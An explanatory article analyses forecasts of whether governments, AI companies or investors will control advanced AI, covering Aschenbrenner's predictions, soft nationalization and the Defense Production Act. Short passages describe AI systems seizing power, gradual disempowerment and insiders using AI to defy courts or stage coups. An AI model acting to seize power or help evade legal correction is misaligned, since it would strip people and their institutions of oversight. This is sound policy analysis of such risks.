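# Forecasts of whether governments, AI companies or investors will control advanced AI

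## What it means to control advanced AI, and who might do it

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. No such system exists yet, but Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other firms that train the most capable models are trying to build one. Superintelligence would be more advanced still, far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Over the last few years, economists, AI researchers and policy analysts have published forecasts of who will control such systems. Some expect governments to take control, some expect the heads of AI companies to keep or seize it, and some expect the owners of capital to end up with nearly everything. Others think no human group will stay in charge.

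Control of advanced AI may bring power over much else, because someone with an AI workforce could carry out very large projects without having to win over human workers. In *Extreme power concentration*, 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, compares this with the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which takes 1.5 million people to run. Workers can refuse, leak or quit, so whoever leads that many people has to convince a good many of them that the work is at least acceptable.

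Control here means the power to decide how to train an AI system, whether to release it, what people may use it for, and when to change it or shut it down. Different people can make these decisions. For example, a defence ministry might direct everything its own copy of a model does but have no say in how the company trains the next model.

### Ownership and control

A share in a company usually carries a claim on the profits and a vote, but neither gives the shareholder a direct say over an AI system. Shareholders vote for directors, the directors appoint a chief executive, and the chief executive and senior staff decide what to train and when to release it. Those decisions can easily differ from what shareholders want. Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means argued in 1932 that ownership and control had separated in major American businesses. As the legal scholar Brian Cheffins recounts in *The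 Rise and Fall (?) of the Berle-Means Corporation*, the pattern became so closely tied to their names that the large American public firm was named after them.

Founders can also sell the rights to most of a company's profits while keeping most of the votes, by having the company issue some shares with many votes and others with few or none. *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) reports that about 10% of American companies going public in 2000 had unequal voting rights, compared with about 35% in 2025. The recent wave is concentrated in technology firms run by their founders and backed by venture capital. In the same data, chief executives at firms with unequal voting rights don't appear to stay in office longer than those elsewhere, so it may still be possible to remove such a founder.

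Economists define control more precisely. *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart, 1986) divides rights over an asset into specific rights, which the parties list in a contract, and residual rights, which cover everything else. Residual control is the right to decide whatever no contract, law or rule has settled in advance. Hart's Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017), gives the example of a power plant built next to a coal mine. The plant's owner signs a long contract for coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter, and the contract doesn't cover it. The mine's owner can keep delivering high-ash coal, which is cheaper to dig, and can charge a high price for switching because the plant has no other mine nearby. If the plant's owner had bought the mine at the start, she could have told the mine to supply cleaner coal.

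Grossman and Hart define ownership as the right to decide whatever contracts leave open. That definition is awkward for AI companies, where someone may have a large claim on the profits but almost no say in decisions. It is safer to use "ownership" in its everyday sense, a claim on profits plus some votes, and to call the right Grossman and Hart describe "residual control".

### A request that no contract covers

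Suppose the founders of a hypothetical AI company hold 50.1% of the votes and are entitled to 10% of the profits. Outside investors hold the other 49.9% of the votes and are entitled to 90% of the profits. A statute lets the state delay the release of a new model by up to 90 days.

In one scenario, the electricity grid operator of an allied country messages an AI company at night to say that hackers are inside its network. The operator wants a private copy of the company's newest, unreleased model to run on its own machines, with the restrictions on offensive hacking removed, and it wants an answer by morning. The company's contracts have all concerned released models, so they don't settle who decides whether to agree.

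The state's only specific right is to delay a release. Lending a copy to a single customer probably isn't a release, and even if a court held that it was, officials could delay it for only 90 days. The statute gives them no power to make the company help or to choose which restrictions to lift. The investors have the most money at stake, since they would bear nine tenths of the loss from a disaster, but the founders can outvote them 50.1 to 49.9 on any simple majority vote. The investors may have negotiated a veto over some decisions, such as a sale of the company, but lending a copy isn't a sale. The founders, acting through the board they elect, therefore have residual control and make the decision, although they receive only a tenth of the profits.

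The founders' residual control lasts only as long as the state leaves the gap in the rules open, because the state, unlike an ordinary party to a contract, can rewrite those rules. The legislature could pass a law on private copies next month, or an official could phone the founders that same night and mention the company's government contracts. How long the founders keep control therefore depends a good deal on how fast officials notice the gap and act.

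A state that wants to close such gaps for good can write a better contract or take ownership. Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny studied this choice using prisons as their example. Governments' contracts with private prison companies cover many things, including food, hygiene and health care, but leave large gaps on guards' use of force and staff quality, so a contractor can save money by hiring cheap, unskilled guards. A government that owns the prison can forbid this, but ownership reduces innovation, because a warden who needs permission to try new ideas has less reason to develop them. The three economists concluded that private provision makes sense for garbage collection but not for the army, the police or foreign policy. Nobody has settled which of these advanced AI most resembles, and people who disagree about that will tend to disagree about state ownership.

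The example can also go wrong if only six engineers know how to remove the restrictions without breaking the model, and all six refuse. Hart makes the same point about the mine: buying it is worth little if its manager is indispensable, since she can demand a huge raise before she changes the coal. Formal control is worth more when the people who carry out orders are replaceable. Advanced AI would make many people replaceable, including the six engineers, and 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that this could give huge power to a very small number of people at the top of a company or government.

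But then the founders depend on the AI itself. Companies train a model to follow a written description of how it should behave, sometimes called a constitution, and no such document covers every case. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is a research note on what happens after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI, close in meaning to advanced AI). In the most obvious arrangement it describes, the project's governing board makes the final decision wherever the constitution is unclear and on any change to it. This is residual control again, with a constitution in place of a contract. It works only if the AI accepts the board's decisions, which the note assumes developers can achieve.

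### State officials, company insiders and investors

State officials rely on force and law to exert control. Forethought regards a private company as the least likely kind of AGI project to become a de facto world government, because the company's home government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company, and can intervene or threaten to. *AI researchers don't understand the state* makes a related argument against joining a particular AI company to help the "good guys" win. It argues that the winner could make the world safe only by stopping everyone else from building AI irresponsibly, which would amount to controlling every government on Earth, and governments would have little reason to allow that. In China, the Communist Party clearly controls the technology firms, even where their interests differ from its own, according to Adam Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, written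 for the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

What officials mostly lack is knowledge. Insight into what the models can and can't do sits largely inside the companies, as Segal observes, and breakthroughs may catch governments unprepared. The money points the same way. Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into AI research outside defence in fiscal 2025, while American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. (The comparison flatters the companies a little, since the first figure leaves out the military and the second isn't limited to research.)

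Company insiders are the founders, chief executives and senior staff who direct an AI company, as distinct from its outside shareholders. They have direct access to its systems, including models the public hasn't seen. Forethought worries that a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board and the largest shareholders, collude with them, or ignore them. In an ordinary company, this would lead to a court order and a new chief executive, so the worry makes sense only if the AI helps the insider defy the order or prevent anyone from issuing it.

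Investors have money and legal title, and the title could become enormously valuable. About half of world output, some $50 trillion a year, now pays for human labour, and 80,000 Hours suggests that a similar fraction might go to AI labour once AI surpasses people at the vast majority of tasks. But this might not give investors control. A manager can pay herself a large salary or reinvest the profits instead of paying them out, which is why, in Hart's account, investors ask for votes as well as a share of the earnings. He cites a study by Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg of venture capital contracts, which often let investors take over if the firm does badly but require them to give up most of their control rights if it does very well. A company on the verge of advanced AI is presumably doing very well, so if its contracts followed that pattern, its early backers would have the least say when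 it mattered most. Investors also need the state's courts and police to enforce their legal title.

The three groups overlap a good deal. Founders are both insiders and shareholders, and many employees hold stock. The state can also become an investor. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI was discussing a 5% holding for the US government. In the invented company above, where the founders have 50.1% of the votes, a 5% stake would bring the state some money but almost no influence. The state's influence would still come from law and pressure. Two forecasters may therefore describe the same arrangement differently, one as the state taking over and the other as the company keeping control, so it helps to ask each of them who would answer the grid operator.

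### If no human group keeps control

Governments, AI companies and investors might all fail to control advanced AI. AI systems could seize power, or people could hand it over without planning to. In the second process, called gradual disempowerment, people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces them. Some years later, the founders of the invented company might still hold their 50.1% and sign every decision. But they would sign whatever their AI advisers recommended, because they couldn't check the reasoning and rivals who stopped to check had lost their customers. It would be hard to say in what sense the founders still decided anything, even though nobody had broken a contract or staged a coup.

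Power concentration differs from gradual disempowerment, though the two are easy to confuse. It means that a few people hold nearly all political and economic power, so some humans are still in charge. It can also happen suddenly and by design, for instance through an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group uses advanced AI to seize or keep power illegitimately. The same pressures can contribute to both outcomes, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. Automation that strips most people of influence might leave a few people in control, or nobody. A forum post, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, sorts the cases by whether humans or AIs end up with the power and whether anyone was seeking it, and treats both as matters of degree. It also points out that gradual disempowerment needn't concentrate power, which could stay spread among many non-human actors.

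Some scenarios in which AI is in charge are not disasters. *All Watched Over* (2026) discusses a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggests, with considerable stated uncertainty, that AI systems aligned to human values might one day decide how to distribute resources to people. The essay likens these AIs to parents and humans to their children. People might live very well under this arrangement, but they would not control it.

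### What kind of forecast, and whether it is one

The published forecasts include dated predictions and scenarios, which have to be judged differently. A dated prediction names an event and a year, so readers can check it when the year comes. A scenario is a story, and the dates it often includes are not predictions. For example, 80,000 Hours tells one that begins in 2029 with a company called Apex AI and ends in 2035, and says that it made up the companies and institutions and that events could go in many other ways. Readers can judge a scenario by whether each step could plausibly follow from the one before, though a long chain of plausible steps can still be unlikely as a whole.

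In a threat analysis, the author works out how somebody could seize power, usually in order to stop them. This can show that a route to power exists, but it's much weaker evidence about whether anyone will take it. Economists who build models start from an assumption, for example that machines can replace human labour in every task, and derive what happens to wages and profits. Even if the derivation is correct, the forecast may be wrong because the assumption fails or because something outside the model, such as a tax or a revolution, changes the outcome.

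Writers sometimes mix predictions about who *will* control advanced AI with arguments about who *should*, even within a paragraph. Forethought argues that the possibility of the first AGI project growing into a world government makes it more desirable for a government to lead that project. It also predicts that if a private company builds AGI first, the state will probably step in anyway. The first claim, which the note calls one consideration among many, is about what would be good, and someone could accept it and reject the prediction, or the reverse. A forecast of concentrated power also does not necessarily imply catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who claims it does must still explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail.

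Letting a preferred answer shape the forecast causes practical problems, because most remedies shift power from one candidate to another. For example, 80,000 Hours raises the possibility that closer government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to grab power and easier for officials to do so. Whether that is a good trade depends partly on how likely each grab was to begin with, which a biased forecast can't help anyone judge.

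## Aschenbrenner's forecast of a US government AI project by 2027 or 2028

The best-known prediction of state control that gives a date is probably in *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024). Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI on how to control AI systems smarter than people, and was starting an investment firm focused on AGI when the essay came out in June 2024. Most of the essay is about how fast AI will improve, but one chapter, *IV. The Project*, is about who will control it.

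Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of AGI project and will be "at the helm". He expects the leading AI companies to merge, Congress to provide trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers to move to a secure site. He also thinks the government should take charge, but he calls his main claim "not normative, but descriptive", so it is fair to judge it as a forecast.

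Aschenbrenner thinks literal nationalization, with the researchers working for the military, is possible, but he expects something smoother. The Defense Department might deal with AI companies as it deals with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Contracts could tie the companies, the big cloud providers and the government into a joint venture, or the companies could agree to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks), much as they made voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023. Shareholders might keep their shares in any of these cases, but a government official would decide whether, for example, a grid operator could have a private copy of the newest model.

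It is less clear how much government involvement would count. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, released with the essay, Patel said he would be less worried if companies kept competing and merely had to talk to the president's national security adviser before a big training run. Aschenbrenner asked whether Skunk Works, the Lockheed Martin division that designs secret aircraft, was part of the US military. He thought there would be heavy government involvement even with private companies, and that he and Patel were only debating its form. The chapter's more specific prediction, a merged effort directed by the government, is the one worth testing, because a prediction of heavy involvement alone could hardly fail.

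### From better models to a government project

In the chapter's account, each new generation of models surprises people who weren't following the trend. By about 2025 or 2026, AI brings big technology companies more than $100 billion a year and beats people with PhDs at raw problem solving. By 2027 or 2028, AI agents are starting to automate software engineering and other office work. Leading scientists, executives and officials gradually come to agree that AGI is close. At some point a model gives a frightening demonstration, perhaps by helping a novice make a bioweapon or by hacking critical systems on its own. Someone may also discover that Chinese spies have infiltrated the American companies. Around 2026 or 2027, the mood in Washington becomes "somber", people at the Pentagon and in Congress ask whether the country needs a Manhattan Project for AGI, and the government mobilizes.

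Aschenbrenner's forecast depends almost entirely on what US officials believe. Better models, a scare and a spy scandal would lead to a government project only if they convinced enough people in Washington that AI will decide wars, and he concedes that a lot depends on when and how that consensus forms. He can extrapolate computing power from a decade of data, but nobody has comparable data for predicting senators' opinions. The forecast also depends on the US having a powerful rival. He told Patel that if AGI had emerged in 2005, when no other country came close to American power, the government could have been less involved.

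Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, instead questioned the first step of the argument, saying that the essay's case for AGI by 2027 rests on assumptions that need more scrutiny. But a later arrival of AGI could just delay the government project, so this objection may matter less for the question of control than it seems to.

### The Manhattan Project and March 2020

Aschenbrenner relies on two precedents to show that a government can ignore a threat and then mobilize suddenly. One is the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard drafted a letter about atomic bombs for Albert Einstein to send to the president. Officials formed a committee, but little happened. Another physicist, Enrico Fermi, waited months for $6,000 in research funding, about $135,000 in today's money. In March 1941 the British government concluded that a bomb was inevitable, but the American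 committee ignored its report for months. The United States launched a full-scale effort that December.

The other precedent he cites is Covid, as he remembers it. In late February and early March 2020, New York's mayor was still encouraging people to go to Broadway shows. Within a few weeks the country had shut down and Congress had appropriated trillions of dollars, more than 10% of GDP.

These cases do show that a government that appeared to be doing little in 2026 could still be running a crash programme in 2028. This also makes the forecast hard to refute before its deadline, because it predicts that officials will do too little at first and then suddenly do a great deal.

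The wartime case also suggests that a country may race against a rival project that doesn't exist. Germany decided against a Manhattan Project of its own in 1942, and the Americans kept racing. In a dispute under *How did Leo do* (2026), a forum post whose author had Anthropic's model Claude check the essay's predictions, several commenters saw little sign that China was racing to AGI. Even if they are right, the US government might act on the belief that China is racing.

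The precedents are weaker evidence about who would end up in charge. In 1941 there was no private bomb industry to take over, and the physicists needed the state's money, whereas AI companies have raised their own. Aschenbrenner calculates that the Manhattan and Apollo programmes cost about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, while the $1 trillion a year he expects the world to invest in AI by 2027 would be about 3% of American GDP. On his numbers, the government would be trying to direct an investment about seven times as large relative to the economy, and shareholders might object.

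The US government's response to Covid is a poor guide to whether it would take control of advanced AI. Most of the money went to households, businesses and public services, and the government got its vaccines by ordering them from competing drug companies, which stayed private and separate. A similar response to AI might involve buying a great deal from AI companies without taking control of them.

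### Whether the government will, and whether it should

Aschenbrenner also argues that private companies can't handle superintelligence, for reasons of security, chain of command and safety. These are reasons the government *should* take over. They support the forecast only where they also give officials a motive to act.

Security is the strongest of Aschenbrenner's reasons to expect the government to step in. A trained model is stored as a large file of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model. In an earlier chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, Aschenbrenner says that the companies protect neither their weights nor their research methods against a serious intelligence service. He cites a security expert who thought that even after a private crash effort, China could probably steal the weights of an AGI if it made this its top priority, and that getting the risk below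 10% would take something close to a government project. Such theft could alarm even officials who don't care about AI's other dangers, so the discovery of spies is a plausible trigger for intervention. But the government could guard a company without directing it. Intelligence agencies could vet the staff and protect the data centres while the founders went on deciding what to train.

The chain-of-command argument is that a chief executive with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and that nobody should hold such power privately. Aschenbrenner would rather trust courts, Congress and generals who refuse illegal orders. He says those institutions have lasted for centuries, while the companies' special governance structures collapsed when first tested. (In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within five days.) Patel objected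 that a president with the same AI could carry out the same coup. That is a serious objection to the view that the government should take over, but it doesn't show that the government won't. A president who wanted more power would have an extra reason to take control of the companies.

Aschenbrenner fears that competing companies will race through the most dangerous period instead of using some of their lead to make the technology safe, and he considers regulation too slow for a situation that changes every week. These are reasons why the government should run an AI project, but they don't show that it will, because officials who don't share his fear of losing control of AI have no reason to act on it. He also isn't confident that a government project would be competent.

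Aschenbrenner also argues that only a government can beat authoritarian rivals to superintelligence and then stop it spreading to other states. This argument supports the forecast somewhat better, since governments already compete over weapons and try to limit their spread. But the chapter infers rather easily that the government will step in because the country will need it to. That assumes governments do what a situation requires, and his own history of 1939 to 1941 shows how long they can fail to do so.

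### Electricity, jet engines and the bomb

Maxwell Tabarrok (2024), in *An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, accepts that investment will rise sharply, that it will produce AGI, and that AGI will be essential to military competition. He denies that a government project follows from this. Armies also depend on electricity, steel, explosives, computing, jet engines and the internet, yet the industries that supply these are mostly private, and the government is a customer, often not the largest.

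Tabarrok argues that a state can leave most of a production process open and guard only the last steps. Electricity and jet engines are not enough to build a B-2 bomber, which also requires particular blueprints and engineers. Nuclear weapons are unusual because governments oversee so much of the supply chain. Tabarrok therefore asks whether AGI will be a weapon as soon as it exists, like a bomb, or something the military has to combine with its own plans and equipment, like electricity. He finds support for the second view in Aschenbrenner's own essay. On a test of real software problems, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, while Devin, a product that adds tools around a model, solved 14 to 23%. If the additions matter that much, the Pentagon can keep its own additions secret and buy the model on the open market.

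The state helped some of these industries more than the reply suggests. The US Army paid for ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, and the Pentagon paid for the network that grew into the internet. But private companies then built most of the computer industry and the internet, so the examples still support Tabarrok's argument.

A defender of Aschenbrenner can answer that a few engineers can build good additions in months, whereas the model needs scarce chips, a vast data centre and unpublished methods. Stealing the weights of an AGI would therefore give a thief most of what they need, unlike stealing the design of a power station, which brings nobody closer to having a bomber. The additions should also matter less as models improve, because a system that can do a remote worker's job can presumably build its own tools.

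Electricity companies have never been in a position to overthrow a government. In the interview, Patel made a similar comparison to a fertilizer manufacturer, who could have blown up ancient Rome. Aschenbrenner replied that the manufacturer can't overthrow the US government today, but a company with superintelligence quite plausibly could.

Tabarrok still seems right that the project isn't inevitable. Military importance alone has rarely led to a government takeover, so the forecast depends on AGI being more like the atomic bomb than like most other military technology. The best replies to his argument mainly justify guarding model weights, chips and data centres, which a government can do without merging companies.

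If officials wait until AGI is unmistakable, as the Covid comparison suggests they might, the technology may have spread too far for one national project to contain. States could control nuclear weapons because they could control uranium and plutonium. But *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a long assessment of the essay, points out that anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit. It adds that methods spread through published papers and reverse engineering, as the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in January 2025 with a model built on a fraction of the leading companies' budgets.

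### The predictions in December 2026

Several of the dates Aschenbrenner gave have now arrived.

| Prediction | Date given | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem solving | 2025 or 2026 | Came true |
| A big technology company earns $100 billion a year from AI products | Mid-2026 | Failed |
| First company worth $10 trillion | 2025 or 2026 | Has all but failed |
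| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | By mid-2026 | Unknown |
| Washington becomes "somber" about AGI | 2026 or 2027 | Mixed signs, not yet fully due |
| A merged government project is under way | Late 2026 to 2028 | Has not happened, not yet due |

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have been the most accurate. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, Claude 3 Opus scored 60% at the time of the essay. By May 2026, according to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 94.3%. Aschenbrenner also predicted that models would improve by thinking for longer before answering, about three months before OpenAI released its first model of that kind.

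Aschenbrenner overestimated AI revenue. He used what he called a very naive extrapolation to predict that a company such as Google or Microsoft would be earning $100 billion a year from AI products by mid-2026. The highest figure in *How did Leo do*, from March, was $60 billion. CAIA's *Chronicles of an Allocator* puts Anthropic's annual rate at $30 billion in April and OpenAI's at $24 billion. One commenter on the forum post thought that missing by less than a factor of two wasn't that bad. That seems fair, because with revenue growing this fast, the gap probably means a delay of months rather than years.

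Aschenbrenner expected a $10 trillion company soon after the $100 billion in revenue. Nvidia was close to $6 trillion in October, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026), and from $6 trillion it would have to grow by another two thirds to reach $10 trillion.

Public evidence can't settle whether key breakthroughs have leaked to China, since a competent spy service would keep it secret. But no spy scandal has yet led the US government to take over the AI companies.

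Nearly all of the period forecast for the merged project remains, and governments can act quickly. After the British concluded in 1941 that an atomic bomb was feasible, the American government took only nine months to begin a full-scale effort. Its decisions about chips are therefore more informative than the lack of a merger so far. During 2025 the government scrapped a broad rule on AI chip exports and authorized 70,000 advanced chips for two companies in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. In December of that year President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell powerful chips to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Officials who regarded AI chips as comparable to bomb material would be very unlikely to sell them to their main rival. The consensus on which the forecast depends had therefore not formed by the end of 2025. Officials put more pressure on AI companies in 2026 but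 did not merge them.

### Calls for a Manhattan Project

Aschenbrenner expected Washington to ask in 2026 or 2027 whether the US needed a Manhattan Project for AGI, but the question came up much sooner. In November 2024, five months after his essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also wanted American leadership in AGI but thought the Manhattan Project was too narrow a model. They preferred the Apollo programme, which they described as a whole-of-society effort.

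The phrase "Manhattan Project" has since become common, though it sometimes means little. The Energy Department called on social media for a "new Manhattan Project" to win the AI race, and Common Dreams' *No, We Don't Need a New Manhattan Project for AI* attacked the call for encouraging an arms race. In November 2025 an executive order used similar language to launch the Genesis Mission, which mobilized the department's national laboratories to speed up science with AI but left the AI companies separate. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

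Some people now want the government to take over AI companies for reasons unlike Aschenbrenner's. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, Ackerman (2026) urges the American left to pursue expropriation, partly because the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, wants the security state more deeply involved in AI.

Gladstone AI, a firm that works on AI and national security, spent a year studying how a national project might work. Its report, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), asserts that China has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American AI companies. If so, the case for government security is stronger, but a merger would be harder to carry out safely, because the new project would start with the same staff and much of the same equipment. The report warns that setting up and securing a project wouldn't be easy.

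*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how to make a single project less dangerous, without taking a position on whether one is likely or desirable. The government might create the project without literally nationalizing any companies, perhaps by using the Defense Production Act to acquire the necessary computing power, though it is unclear whether that would work in practice. The seven safeguards include ways for both technical staff and leaders to trigger an emergency pause, and a fast channel for warnings about dangerous capabilities, modeled on a Cold War system that cut the time urgent intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

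The safeguard that bears most directly on control is a board of technical experts that Congress would empower to approve or block the training of new models. Neither the project's director nor, on paper, the president could then start a major training run without the board's consent.

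## Forecasts of state control without state ownership

Aschenbrenner expects the US government to merge the AI companies and direct the merged organization. Later in 2024, other researchers responded that it wouldn't need to. They forecast "soft nationalization", in which the companies stay private while the government gradually gains a decisive say over them through law, contracts, access and pressure.

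The forecasters reasoned that private American companies were building the most capable models and would probably be among the first to build advanced AI. Such systems could change the balance of military power, for example through autonomous weapons and cyberattacks, and the US government has for decades treated any threat to its military lead as unacceptable. The forecasters therefore expected officials to want more say over the companies as the models improved. They thought this had begun in 2022, when the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips. They didn't expect the US government to slow AI development unless China agreed to slow down too.

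The forecasters doubted that officials would go as far as ownership, mainly because of the cost. Many American policymakers believe that private competition gave the country its lead and would hesitate to end it. Google, Microsoft and Meta are each worth more than $1 trillion, and their AI teams are so closely tied to their other businesses that the government couldn't easily buy the AI part alone. Shareholders would fight a takeover in court and in Congress. Officials could probably get most of what they wanted with much less trouble, so the forecasters regarded full ownership as a last resort.

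### The levers

The forecast lists thirteen groups of policy levers, most of which run from mild to drastic. Oversight could range from regular reports to officials stationed inside the company, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. The government could advise a company's managers or choose them, as it did in 2008 at the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. It could request disclosure of large training runs, require licenses for them, or ban them. Other levers concern customers, permitted uses, computing power, security clearances, researchers' travel, secrecy, off switches and profits. The government could also buy shares, including a "golden share" that carries a veto over major decisions.

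The forecasters expect officials to combine these levers to suit the emergency, and they give three invented scenarios as examples. In one, set in 2027, China and Saudi Arabia lure away top researchers with salaries in the tens of millions of dollars, and Washington restricts researchers' travel and posts liaison officers at the companies. In another, set in 2029, intelligence agencies learn that China is developing drone swarms that fight without human direction. The government then puts its own people on company boards, requires security clearances and issues permits for the best chips. In the third, set in 2035, a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design bioweapons, and the government buys the startup, which is much easier to buy than Google. This is the only scenario in which the government buys a company outright.

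The list is so broad that the forecast could come true without much changing. Banks, drug makers and nuclear plants are already subject to many of these measures, and few people would call them nationalized. Early readers objected to the label for this reason, and the forecasters conceded that it didn't suit the milder measures. Tech Policy Press' *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* uses an even broader definition. It counts subsidies, export controls and dependence on government contracts as the start of nationalization, and concludes that the nationalization of AI has already begun. That is true under its definition, which doesn't specify who makes the decisions. The forecast is worth testing only in its stronger form, in which officials get their way on important decisions.

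### Triolo's stages and triggers

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a summer 2026 essay by the technology analyst Paul Triolo, predicts the order in which the US government would likely use its levers. Triolo expects a staged escalation instead of a sudden takeover. He thinks the word "nationalization" hides the real issues, which are who holds the models, who may release them, who gets access and who has the final say. The last column of the table below applies his stages to the earlier example of an allied grid operator that asks overnight for an unrestricted copy of an unreleased model.

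| Stage | What officials gain | Who would answer the grid operator |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Reports on training, safety tests, incidents and large computing clusters | The founders |
| Conditional permission | A say over some releases, risky uses and who may use a model | The founders, if officials agree |
| Operational integration | Models in secure government facilities, first call on chips and power, and some direction of the company's capacity | Officials for the government's copy, the founders for any other |
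| Seizure | Ownership | Officials |

In mid-2026, Triolo thought that the visibility stage had partly arrived and that formal nationalization was not close. He expected officials to consider seizure seriously only if the earlier measures failed or a crisis occurred.

Four kinds of event could push the US government toward this kind of control. A model might cross a widely recognized threshold in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning. Officials might learn of a major training run too late, or find that they couldn't evaluate it themselves. The armed forces might grow dependent on the models and demand guaranteed access and the right to override the company. Or China might make a breakthrough, or turn out to have combined its best models with its weapons in a way that threatened the American lead.

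AI companies can set off the first of these triggers themselves. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because of its hacking abilities and gave it only to selected organizations. Triolo thinks a company that does this has already accepted the main premise of state control, that some models are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. These triggers overlap with those of Aschenbrenner, who also expects a frightening demonstration and trouble with China. The two forecasts differ mainly over how frightened officials will respond.

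Triolo expects soft nationalization to advance more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. When an incident shows that nobody has settled who may delay a release, agencies ask for new powers. Cloud companies may also gain influence, because they host the models and can see how people misuse them. Amazon's cloud division reportedly alerted officials to the problem that led to the temporary restriction on Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June. In such cases, the AI company, its cloud provider and the government may share control.

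Triolo expects state control of AI companies to look closer to the defence industry, with private owners, security clearances and government priority in a crisis. He argues that a direct takeover would be much messier, because the companies have cloud contracts, chip orders, energy deals and millions of customers, and seizing one would raise questions of compensation, liability, intellectual property and antitrust that nobody could settle quickly.

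Staff who chose a company for its mission might also leave if the Pentagon became their employer. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, a personal newsletter, jhallard observes that Meta offered researchers tens of millions of dollars each and still hadn't caught up with the leading companies, whereas Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over safety.

Much of this reasoning assumes that the companies remain rich. The government took a majority of General Motors in 2009 because the company was bankrupt and its old shares were worth almost nothing. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) recommends, rather than forecasts, state ownership in a similar situation. This route to ownership would be cheaper than either forecast considers, because a collapse in AI company valuations would remove much of the cost that is supposed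 to deter officials.

### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is the main American law that lets the government direct private companies for defence purposes. The legal scholar Rozenshtein (2026) analysed its reach in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, after the defence secretary threatened to use the law in a dispute over military uses of AI.

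The Act lets the president require companies to fill government orders before others. Agencies use this power routinely, and an AI company subject to it would supply the government with the same product as its other customers, only sooner. The president can also require a company to accept a contract, and can "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks national defence requires. The government used the allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, but officials have barely used it since. A separate part of the Act lets the government collect information, and President Biden used it in a 2023 order that made AI companies report on their training runs and safety tests. That order has since been rescinded.

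It's unclear whether the government can make a company supply something it doesn't normally sell. Some agencies have claimed that it can, but the Act doesn't clearly grant this power, and the regulations generally let companies refuse such orders unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. If officials want an existing model without the contract terms that forbid certain uses, they can argue that it's the same product on new terms, and the company can reply that the restrictions are part of what it sells. Rozenshtein thinks the broad wording of the allocation power gives the government the slightly stronger argument.

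An order to retrain a model is harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. Rozenshtein compares such an order to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which one judge refused to order. The comparison is loose, because the FBI relied on a weaker law. A company could also argue that training a model is speech, and that forcing the company to remove the model's values violates the First Amendment. Nobody knows how the courts would rule. In the grid operator's case, officials might well obtain a copy of the model under the Act. But if the model was trained to refuse to help with offensive hacking, they would have a much weaker claim to make the company's engineers remove that refusal.

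The government might not need to win such a case. Breaking an order under the Act can be a crime, so a company would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend the order. Rozenshtein points out that a credible threat may change a company's behaviour before the government issues any order.

The Defense Production Act's definition of national defence is unlikely to stop a president from using the law on advanced AI, since presidents can already interpret it broadly enough to cover petrol. In *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026), the Department of Energy announced up to $150 million under the Act for oil refineries and related facilities. Grabow (2026) complains in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties now use the law to subsidize favoured industries.

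A bigger weakness is that the Act keeps expiring. Congress has renewed it more than fifty times but let it lapse in October and November 2025. Agencies couldn't issue new priority contracts during the gap, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* says most of the Act's powers were due to expire again on September 30, 2026, and describes a bill to extend them for five years. The administration was still announcing spending under the Act in October.

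### Seizure and compensation

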